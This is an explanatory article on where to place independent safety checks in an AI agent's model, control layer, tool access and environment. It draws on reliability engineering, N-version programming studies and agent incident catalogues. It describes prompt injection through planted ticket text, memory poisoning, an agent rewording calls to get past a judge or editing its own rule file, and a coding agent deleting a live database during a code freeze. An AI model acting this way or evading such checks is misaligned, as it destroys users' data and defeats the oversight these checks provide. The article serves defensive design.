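# Where to place independent safety checks in an AI agent's model, control layer and tool access

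## The layers of an AI agent and what makes a check independent

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and tools it uses to act over many steps. It can read files, run programs, query a database or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies use agents for programming, customer support and running computer systems. An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone has seen them, so companies add safety checks. A check is any component that examines an input, a proposed action or a result and can stop it or raise an alarm. It may be a dozen lines of pattern matching or a second language model. Where a check is placed determines what information it can use and who can switch it off.

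*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything except the model. Harnesses vary widely in how much safety machinery they include. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox (a walled-off area for running programs) on three operating systems.

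When placing checks, it helps to divide an AI agent into four layers. The core model is the trained model that proposes each action. The control layer is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its loop and passes on its tool calls. The tool-access layer consists of the credentials, permissions, gateways and limits that determine what a tool call can do. The execution environment is the machine, network and shared services in which tool calls take effect, including any sandbox. Grouping the last three layers together would be too coarse, because a test inside the control layer shares that layer's bugs, while a limit on a database account does not.

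The example throughout is an invented company whose operations agent reads tickets, edits code and runs database commands. The agent makes 20,000 tool calls a month. Ten of them, or one in 2,000, would do serious harm if they ran, and the rest are harmless.

### One tool call from proposal to effect

Suppose someone files a ticket saying that the shop's website is slow and asking for old session records to be cleared out. The control layer puts the ticket, the company's standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt. The core model replies with a structured request that names the database tool and gives a command to delete all session records from before January. The database is still untouched. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result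 back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

A gate is a check that must return its verdict before an action runs, which is possible because there is an interval between request and execution. A monitor watches a stream of actions or reasoning and might not respond until after an action has run.

This is one of the month's ten harmful requests. Nobody mentioned in the ticket that the company's database automatically deletes an order whenever the session record it refers to is deleted. Clearing the old sessions will therefore delete months of orders.

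The core model is the first place something can go wrong. It may choose the wrong table or misread a date. It may also follow a sentence that a stranger planted in the ticket and worded like an instruction from the company, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a failure to keep commands apart from content. A check at this stage is best placed to assess the purpose of a request, because it can compare the request with the ticket and, where the provider exposes it, with the model's written reasoning. It has no access to the database, so it cannot take the rule about orders into account.

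Companies often write rules such as "never delete customer data" into an agent's standing instructions. Such a rule looks like a check but isn't one, because nothing enforces it beyond the model's own interpretation. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4 to 16% of the security rules in the sample had a built-in control that could apply the same rule, depending on how close a match Yan required.

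Next the request reaches the control layer, where most companies would think of putting a gate. The gate might be a rule layer, which applies fixed, hand-written rules and never uses a model's output as its verdict, or a model judge, which is a language model that reads the proposed action and returns a verdict. Either can have the exact text of the call and the history of the session. The faults here are ordinary software faults, such as a loop that ignores a late verdict or a changed setting that turns approvals off. A gate in the customer's control layer cannot stop calls to a few tools, including web search and one form of code execution, because Anthropic runs them on its own servers and the customer's software is usually notified only after the call has finished.

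The tool-access layer decides whether the agent's credentials permit the deletion. Most failures here come from excessive access, such as an account that can delete data when the task only requires reading it, or that can open the live database when the task concerns a test copy. A check in this layer can reliably identify the account, the target and the operation because it does not depend on the model's description of them, but it has little information about purpose or content. Yan illustrates this limit with two rules. A permission rule can block the exact command "rails credentials", but no built-in control in Claude Code can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and cannot read a commit's contents.

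The command runs in the execution environment, and the loss of the orders becomes visible only there. A check on the database could hold the deletion in an unfinished transaction, count the orders it would remove, and cancel it. Other controls at this level limit the damage without examining the command. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Claude Code can write only to the folder in which the user started it and that folder's subfolders, and an optional sandbox isolates its shell commands from the rest of the file system and from the network. The weakness of checks at this level is that they may act too late to prevent harm, as when a monitor notices missing orders a minute after the deletion.

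The tool's result then returns to the prompt, and this step deserves its own check. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool outputs usually re-enter the prompt with no mark of how far to trust them, and that most agents treat them as authoritative although they come from the least trusted source in the chain. A customer's comment in a database record can therefore steer the agent's next tool call. If the agent has long-term memory, one session can store poisoned text that another acts on weeks later, and a check that covers only one session at a time cannot connect the two events.

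Chu also gives a proof that a check which reads only one layer's data cannot detect an attack whose payload sits entirely in another's. The proof is short because it relies heavily on the assumption that the seven layers have no data in common. Chu defines them that way, but a planted instruction in a ticket will often reappear in the text of the call it causes. The deletion of the orders is still a clear example of what the proof describes, because nothing in the ticket, the prompt or the command reveals it.

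### Series, parallel and the multiplication argument

A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops or flags. The joint miss rate of a stack of checks is the share of harmful actions that every check in the stack lets through.

In reliability engineering, a series system fails if any part fails, while a parallel system fails only if all its parts fail. In an example from Auburn University lecture notes, four units that are each 95% reliable form a system that is about 81.5% reliable in series and 99.9994% reliable in parallel.

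Gates behave as a parallel arrangement for misses, since a harmful call gets through only if every gate misses it, but as a series for false alarms, since any one gate can hold up harmless work. This is easy to confuse because a diagram shows the gates one behind another along the path of the call, which looks like series. Because of this difference, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of gates for agent actions, accounts for misses and false alarms separately.

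The case for stacking gates rests on a multiplication. For two gates A and B, and counting harmful actions only,

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (the share of A's misses that B also misses).

If each gate misses 10%, and B does no worse on A's misses than on anything else, the result is 10% of 10%, or 1%. One gate would let through one of the operations agent's ten harmful calls a month, or twelve a year. Two gates would let through 1.2 a year. A third of the same quality would bring it down to one in about eight years, which is a remarkable return on three mediocre gates. (Ten per cent is a realistic figure. On actions that Yang's test sets labelled as ones to block, a rule layer missed 13.4% and one of the model judges 10.5%.)

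Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the two gates' errors are statistically independent, meaning that B is equally likely to miss a call whether or not A misses it. If B misses half of what A misses, the joint miss rate is 5%, and the company has six serious incidents a year instead of the roughly one it planned for. If B misses everything that A misses, the company is back at twelve. B's own miss rate is 10% in all three cases, so testing B alone would not distinguish them.

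The reliability handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, also assumes independent failures in its basic series model. That assumption is reasonable for parts that wear out separately, but much less so for software, where every copy contains the same design error. When Yang measured pairs of gates, some pairs missed about as often as the product of their individual miss rates predicts, while others missed several times more often.

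Gates with independent errors catch more harm, but they also raise more false alarms, which makes the stack tiresome to work with. If each gate stops 1% of about 20,000 harmless calls a month, one gate interrupts about 200. Two gates interrupt about 398 if their errors are independent, but only about 200 if they always err together.

### Three things "independent" can mean

Statistical independence is a property of the errors, so designers can't build it in, and someone has to count the errors to find out whether it holds. Designers can choose how a check works, what it reads and who controls it, and people call a check independent based on any one of these.

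Independence most often means using a different mechanism. Nuclear engineers have studied this for longer than software companies have. Preckshot's 1994 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, calls it design diversity, the idea that different approaches to the same problem should fail in different ways. The manual warns that different designs may still contain the same elements and that, in the extreme case, two suppliers may relabel and sell circuit boards from a single manufacturer. The equivalent for agents would be two safety products from different sellers that both query the same language model. A rule layer and a model judge differ in mechanism about as much as two gates can, but a judge that runs on the agent's own core model hardly differs from the agent it is judging.

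A check can also be independent by using different information, which Preckshot calls signal diversity. A boiling-water reactor can shut down on a rise in neutron flux or on a rise in pressure. Some events cause both, so the plant can still detect them if it loses one measurement. All of a reactor's lines of defence depend on sensors, and the manual describes the possibility that one failed sensor might disable more than one line as a serious concern. Most action gates have only one sensor, the text of the call, and in Yang's experiment every gate received only that text. Given the command to delete old sessions, a rule layer and a model judge would both see a deletion with a sensible date filter and would very likely pass it, though for entirely different reasons. A count of the orders that disappear would give the check a second signal.

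In the remaining sense, which concerns authority, a check is independent if neither the agent nor its control layer can change, skip or overrule it. Reactor designers separate the control system, which runs the plant from day to day, from the protection system, which shuts it down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-47* records that plants do not rely on the control systems for any safety function. Engineers sometimes claim that two programs on one computer are independent because the operating system keeps them apart. According to Preckshot's manual, this claim is difficult to defend if it depends on the operating system working. A gate that runs as a function inside the agent's control layer has an even weaker claim to independence, because a bug or edit that breaks the control loop can also disable the gate.

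Some checks have more authority over an agent than others. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control and a sandbox as an operating-system boundary. It adds that the user cannot unset a managed policy, which the organisation sets, but can unset anything else. A check's independence also depends on who runs it. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which describes the agency's independent software testing, uses a definition from the engineering body IEEE that includes managerial and financial independence, meaning that a separate organisation chooses what to examine and gets its budget from elsewhere. A team that owns both the agent and the gate's settings can loosen the gate when it is behind schedule.

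Giving a check more authority does not improve its decisions. For example, a limit of 10,000 rows per deletion, set on an account that the agent cannot alter, will still allow a disastrous deletion of 9,000 rows.

The operations company can easily end up with one kind of independence and believe that it has all three. Suppose it already has a model judge and adds a rule layer like the one Yang tested, which compares the text of each action with 174 patterns. The developers keep the patterns in a file in the code repository. The rule layer uses a different mechanism from the judge, but it has the same information, so the deletion of the sessions gets past both. It also has no authority over the agent, because editing files in that repository is the agent's job. The agent could weaken the check without any malice, for example by editing a rule to resolve a ticket about a legitimate database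 change that the rule is blocking.

The company can close both gaps without better patterns. It can move the file to a location where the agent's credentials don't allow writing, and it can have the database report, before the gate decides, how many rows a command would remove from each table. To get the row count, the gate needs its own database connection, which can drop. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether the gate will fail closed, which means refusing the action whenever the check breaks or times out.

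## Why duplication protects against hardware faults but not against shared design errors

The habit of multiplying failure rates comes from hardware, where it often works. Disks wear out, chips leave the factory with cracked joints, and stray particles flip bits in memory, but these faults mostly affect one part at a time. When one disk fails, the identical disk beside it is probably still working, so an exact copy makes a good backup.

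A design fault is a mistake in the plan that all the copies follow. All software faults are design faults, because code doesn't wear out. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program which fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, so identical copies that receive this input will all fail together.

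Software failures still look random because nobody can predict which input will arrive next. A disk and a program might each fail once in 1,000 requests, so their failure rates alone don't distinguish them. But adding a second disk can reduce the rate at which both fail together towards one in a million, while adding a second copy of the program leaves it at one in 1,000.

A core model is like software in this respect. Every instance of a model uses the same learned parameters, so a second instance has the same learned flaws as the first.

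### Majority voting and the beta factor

The classic way to use copies is triple redundancy with majority voting. Three units do the same job, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each unit works with probability R, independently of the others. All three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The system works in either case, so

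system reliability = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99 this comes to about 0.9997, so the system fails about once in 3,400 uses instead of once in 100. The formula assumes that the voter never fails. Voting improves reliability only if R is above 0.5. At 0.5 it makes no difference, and below that the majority is wrong more often than a single unit.

Voting differs from the stack of gates described earlier, in which any one gate could stop a call. Suppose the operations company has three gates with independent errors, each with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If any one gate can block a call, 0.1% of harmful calls get through and the gates interrupt about 594 harmless calls a month. If blocking a call takes two gates, 2.8% of harmful calls get through, but the interruptions fall to about six a month.

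Hardware engineers don't fully trust duplicated components to fail independently either. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components at once, as when a flood disables two pumps in the same room. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

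The beta-factor model accounts for such causes with one number. Beta (β) is the share of each channel's failures that come from a shared cause and therefore disable every channel. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

joint failure ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause they share. The shared cause makes both fail on 0.1 × 0.001 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Independent failures coincide on only 0.0009² of demands, which is less than 1 in a million. Both channels therefore fail together on about 1 in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than the 1 in 1,000,000 found by multiplying their failure rates.

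A third channel would barely improve on this, because βp stays the same however many channels there are. Halving β would halve the rate of joint failure. So once a system has two channels, shared causes of failure deserve most of the attention. But someone has to estimate β, and for software there is no obvious reason why it should be as low as 10%.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

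Because identical copies of a program can't protect against a design fault, N-version programming uses different versions. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Supporters expected teams that worked apart to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this expectation with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from a set of radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether certain echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared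 the 241 values each program produced for each input with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of inputs. Yet at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

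A shared teacher doesn't explain this, because each common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification. Both look like mistakes a competent person would make at a tricky point in the problem.

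Combining the programs was still worthwhile. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for a three-program vote, against 0.0007 for one program, an improvement of about 17 times. The voting formula, which assumes that the programs fail independently, predicts an improvement of more than 450 times.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students, who argued that the result reflected a casual classroom process. In the passages Knight and Leveson quote, the critics object that the problem was too small to allow different solutions, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cite a six-program study at UCLA in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance,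 only one pair of them identical.

Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is a mistake, because a voter compares outputs. In their data, programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short specification did.

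The critics had a point about scale, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one problem they used. But the critics' claim that a better process would restore independence needed data, and the next large experiment went against it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. The study again rejected independence, though the shortfall was much smaller. A three-program vote failed at a rate of 0.0002, roughly twice what the voting formula gives for programs with that study's average failure rate of 0.006. Separately written programs evidently fail together more often than chance would predict, but how much more often varies a good deal between problems.

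### Difficulty that every program shares

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never speak to one another can write programs that fail on the same inputs. They assumed only that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random and independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over the inputs as they occur in use, which gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

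probability that both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The squared mean is the result of simply multiplying the programs' failure probabilities. Shared difficulty adds the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programs that rarely fail can still be strongly dependent if their few failures fall on the same few inputs.

The formula applies equally well to gates. Suppose that the company picks its gates from a population whose members miss 1% of ordinary harmful calls, which make up 90% of the total, and 91% of an awkward kind, which make up the other 10%. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 10%, the same as for the mediocre gates considered earlier. Two such gates have a joint miss rate of

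0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.0829,

or about 8.3%, against 1% under independence. (The squared mean contributes 0.01 and the variance 0.0729.) A second gate would therefore reduce the company's twelve serious incidents a year only to about ten, and a third would reduce them to nine. In the terms of the beta-factor model, β is about 83%.

Majority voting helps even less. Three voting gates would miss 9.8% of harmful calls. On the awkward calls, voting raises the miss rate from 91% to almost 98%, because most of the gates are usually wrong. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting raises the failure rate on any input where more than half of the population of program versions fails. In one of their constructed examples, the overall failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises if more are added.

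Shared difficulty can increase the number of versions needed even when no input is that bad. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no more than 10% of programs fail on any input, and the average program fails twice in 10,000 uses. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a vote below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty, it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee made up these distributions because they had almost no data to estimate them from. The formula gives the average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair can do better or worse.

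The formula changes if the two programs come from different populations. Littlewood and Miller examined this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

probability that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

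Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different gates can do better than independence would predict. Suppose again that each gate misses 91% of the calls it finds difficult and 1% of the rest, but that the two gates have trouble with non-overlapping tenths of the harmful calls. The joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.91 × 0.01, or about 0.19%. That is about a fifth of the rate under independence, and the company would have one incident in a little over four years. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that the same is theoretically possible for redundant hardware, with differences in operating conditions taking the place of differences in difficulty.

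Designers should choose a second gate that easily catches what the first one tends to miss. The deletion of old session records gets past a judge that reads only the command, but a gate that counts the affected orders catches it easily. The counting gate would miss a command that sends a single password to a stranger, which the judge might well catch.

Deliberately making duplicates different also has drawbacks. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and systems engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one type of processor.

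The covariance between an agent and its check matters, as does the covariance between two checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the formula to a model that writes software and a second model that looks for flaws in it. If both learned from similar material, the second may tend to accept the same patterns that the first tends to get wrong. The second model would then miss the first model's own flaws more often than planted ones, so a test with planted flaws would overstate its reliability. Buying the two models from different vendors removes only part of the overlap, since vendors typically train on much of the same public text. A fixed-rule analyser doesn't share this weakness for the kinds of fault it covers. Ghanem presents the full argument, which extends to models that write, defend and attack software, as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement.

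### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing a program several times used to be expensive, which limited N-version programming to a few safety-critical industries. Coding agents have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students, keeping the original specification, the 200-test entry requirement and the million random inputs. The programs came from 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, covering five tools (including Claude Code and Codex), 23 models and three languages.

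Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. The other 21 often failed together. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, when 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. This 3.7-fold excess isn't really comparable with the tenfold excess among the students, because adding programs raises the expected number of joint failures while the same few hundred hard inputs still cause nearly all the observed ones. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures when 2.7 would be expected, a 155-fold excess.

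Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the triangle has an obtuse angle. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools. Ron and colleagues took the programs that had failed at least once and compared every pair that came from different tools. In 87 of these 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

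Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of the 48 programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, so voting is useful in practice, as they conclude. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting eliminated the blunders that only one program made. About 32% of trios still failed on something. Those trios failed on 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, which is the pattern to expect if one particular error was shared by most of the programs in nearly all of those trios. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed, so choosing Codex would have beaten voting if anyone had known beforehand that it was the right tool.

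That study used a single specification, with one program per combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers more ground, with twelve models, five languages and 224 problems in the style of programming contests. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure rose to 72% on tests at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, since one would expect most programs to struggle with boundary cases.

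Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that these gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%.

Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. A company that gives its agent's model a second prompt to act as a strict reviewer may therefore not gain an independent check, though this is an extrapolation, since reviewing is a different task from writing code. The choice of models mattered much more, and some pairs of strong models came fairly close to independence on ordinary tests.

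These figures describe a selected set of cases. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all or nearly none of the models solved, and they discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Most of the twelve models were also small or fairly old, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger models may produce different numbers, although Ron and colleagues used newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and still found the same error in programs from different vendors' models.

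### Which errors a second sample can catch

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so two samples from one model are not exact copies. Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem Computers, dealt with a similar complication in his 1985 report *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* He distinguished repeatable bugs (Bohrbugs), which appear whenever the triggering input does, from transient bugs (Heisenbugs), which depend on accidents of timing or memory and usually vanish on a second attempt. He expected most bugs in mature software to be transient, because testing finds the repeatable ones before release.

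If he was right, a second copy of the same program is still worth having, as long as it runs under slightly different conditions. Tandem built its computers on this principle. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study in which Tandem systems, running two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines, tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused. The two machines were rarely in exactly the same state, so the conditions that stopped one often didn't arise on the other.

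Changing the input slightly can have the same effect. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight ran the programs from the 1986 study and, when one failed, tried it again on a slightly different input. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

How much a second sample from a language model helps depends on how often the model makes the same error on the same prompt. If the error appears in 5% of samples, a second sample will repeat it one time in twenty, but if it appears in 95%, a second sample is nearly worthless. The average error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model that errs 10% of the time on average could be making occasional errors on every prompt or failing almost always on a tenth of them. This is Eckhardt and Lee's calculation again, with samples from one model in place of programs from many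 programmers.

An agent handling the ticket that asks for old session records to be cleared out might misread the date and write June instead of January. That error is probably transient, and a second sample would probably have the right date, so a control layer that compared the two could pause the call. The loss of the orders is a repeatable error. Nothing in the prompt shows that the command would cause it, so practically every sample will propose the same harmful command, and their agreement is no evidence that the command is safe. An instruction that a stranger planted in the ticket may fall anywhere between transient and repeatable, since the model might follow it in some samples and ignore it in others.

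Changing the model's input might fix an error that it repeats across samples, but taking more samples won't. The control layer could show the model the database's row counts and then ask again. It could also remove the ticket's free text, which contains the planted instruction, from the prompt and ask for a second proposal.

Randomness can also weaken a gate. Suppose a model judge has an independent 10% chance of passing a certain harmful call on each attempt. An agent that keeps resubmitting the call will get it past the judge within five attempts about 41% of the time. The company can prevent this by storing each refusal and applying it whenever the same call is repeated, though an agent that rewords the command slightly would still get a new verdict.

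## Finding the layers where failures concentrate

To choose checks that cover each other's gaps, a company needs to know what goes wrong and where. It should begin with the harms it wants to avoid, such as lost orders, a leaked password or a shop that goes offline. For each harm, someone traces events backwards from the damage, through the execution environment, the tool-access layer, the control layer and the core model, to the request that set the agent to work. The earliest point where something went wrong is the first fault. The same person then works forwards again and lists every check that could have stopped the harm, including checks the company doesn't have.

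The company should record both the layer where an error begins and the layer where it is easiest to stop, because they are often different. With the lost orders, for example, the error begins with the database's deletion rule, in the execution environment, but it is easiest to stop at a gate in front of the database that counts the affected orders. If the company recorded only where the error began, it would fix that rule and remain exposed to similar ones.

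Tracing also needs a stopping point, since any failure eventually leads back to the decision to use an agent. A workable rule is to stop at the earliest cause the company could realistically have changed.

### Testing a suspected cause

A plausible trace can still be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent held credentials for the live database, and its development work shared that database with the live site. Tracing the failure only to the core model would miss this access, though it would seem plausible because the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission.

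Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether the shared database caused the failure. They built two offline copies of the situation. In one, the software's tests shared the live database, so an agent that ran them to check its own work would wipe 1,206 records. In the other, the tests used a temporary database and everything else was the same. Agents running on current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it.

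Separating the databases would therefore have been enough to prevent the loss, at least in this reconstruction. Other checks might have worked too. When the researchers gave the same task three times each to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both agents asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing.

The researchers built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents, for an average of $3.28 each. Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33% of sessions when the suspected cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explained 2%. This suggests that a company should examine an agent's surroundings before replacing the model. Older or weaker models caused the reported harm in 23 replications where none of the five did, so the choice of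 model still matters if the alternative is an old one.

### Demonstrated attacks and actual accidents

Most companies have had too few incidents to see a pattern, so they turn to public collections. Wang, Alam and colleagues used ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents, to gather a catalogue of 253 reports and build replications from the catalogue. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76 of the reports. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

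The study included 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose led to harm. Two language models from different vendors labelled the cause of each incident, and a third model settled their disagreements. One of the researchers then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with all of their cause and attacker labels.

Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, account for 82 of the 199 incidents, more than any other cause. A company that stopped reading there would put its first check on incoming text. But 89 of the incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product, and 76 of those are prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild, meaning in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. (The other 38 incidents come from vendors' evaluations of their own models and from reports on attack campaigns.)

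In real-world incidents, agents most often acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23), or took a drastic step that a human process would have held for confirmation (21). In one case, a personal assistant agent shortened its conversation history to save space and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them. It then deleted more than 200 emails. The control layer failed first, by dropping the instruction, but a mail account without permission to delete would have prevented the deletions.

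The labels are more reliable about whether there was an attacker than about the cause. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, its labels matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the cause in 55. The same model had settled the original disagreements, so an outside coder might agree less often. The two leading causes, at 23 and 21, are too close to rank.

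A second collection shows the same split between demonstrations and accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

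That 24% depends mainly on how events became public, so it is not the chance that an agent will do harm. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 attacks and accidents observed in use involved realised harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 research demonstrations and privately reported vulnerabilities. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Leaving out that website raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

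Mixing sources can also create false patterns, such as an exaggerated link between autonomy and harm. Among the 336 records, realised harm appears in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. The gap is much smaller among events observed in use, where harm appears in 30 of 33 records about autonomous systems and 6 of 7 about assistants.

One curator assigned or settled the registry's labels. A second person reviewed all of them but could see the existing labels, so the review doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same label. The two collections also draw on many of the same public reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate.

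Prompt injection might be rare in the wild because few attackers try it, because models resist it, or because victims don't notice it. Replications of twelve published injection attacks on real products offer some evidence that models resist. Five current models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions, although the planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. But published attacks are the ones vendors have had the most opportunity to prepare for. The same models did far worse with malicious tools and packages that a user had asked them to install or use, causing harm in 49 to 73% of sessions.

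### How the coding rule chooses the layer

The studies also disagree because they define layers differently. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) assigned 52 of 62 documented agent failures mainly to a layer they call "control". This layer is much wider than the control layer described earlier, as it covers everything that governs a single agent, including its planning, guardrails, limits on cost and steps, and permissions to use tools. They assigned the rest to interaction between agents (7), human oversight (2) and operations such as deployment and rollback (1).

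Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest layer that could have interrupted it had that layer worked properly. This rule favours the control layer, because a well-designed single agent could have interrupted most of the failures. They acknowledge this and had expected more failures in the other layers. They also recorded every additional layer that contributed, and 51 of the 62 failures had at least one. Of the 52 control failures, 43 also involved operations and 36 also involved human oversight.

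Language models also did this coding. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 between two differently worded prompts to one model, and 0.64 between that model and one from a second vendor. The first author settled the disagreements, and doing so after the second comparison increased the sample from 50 failures to 62.

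Agreement was much worse on the additional layers. For each failure, both vendors' models assigned, on average, only about 17% of the additional layers that either one assigned. The claim that most failures cross several layers therefore depends on the least reliable part of the coding.

Software repositories give a different picture because developers record faults there whether or not anyone suffered harm. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 open-source agent projects, using a language model to remove items that weren't about faults. They then analysed a sample of 385 by hand, working in batches and settling unclear cases together. The result was 34 types of fault in four groups:

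| Group | Faults |
|---|---:|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 |
| Reasoning and control | 86 |
| Context and memory | 67 |
| Tools and outside services | 62 |

(These add up to 370, and the missing 15 are unexplained.) In a survey of 145 developers, 84% said the categories covered the faults they had encountered.

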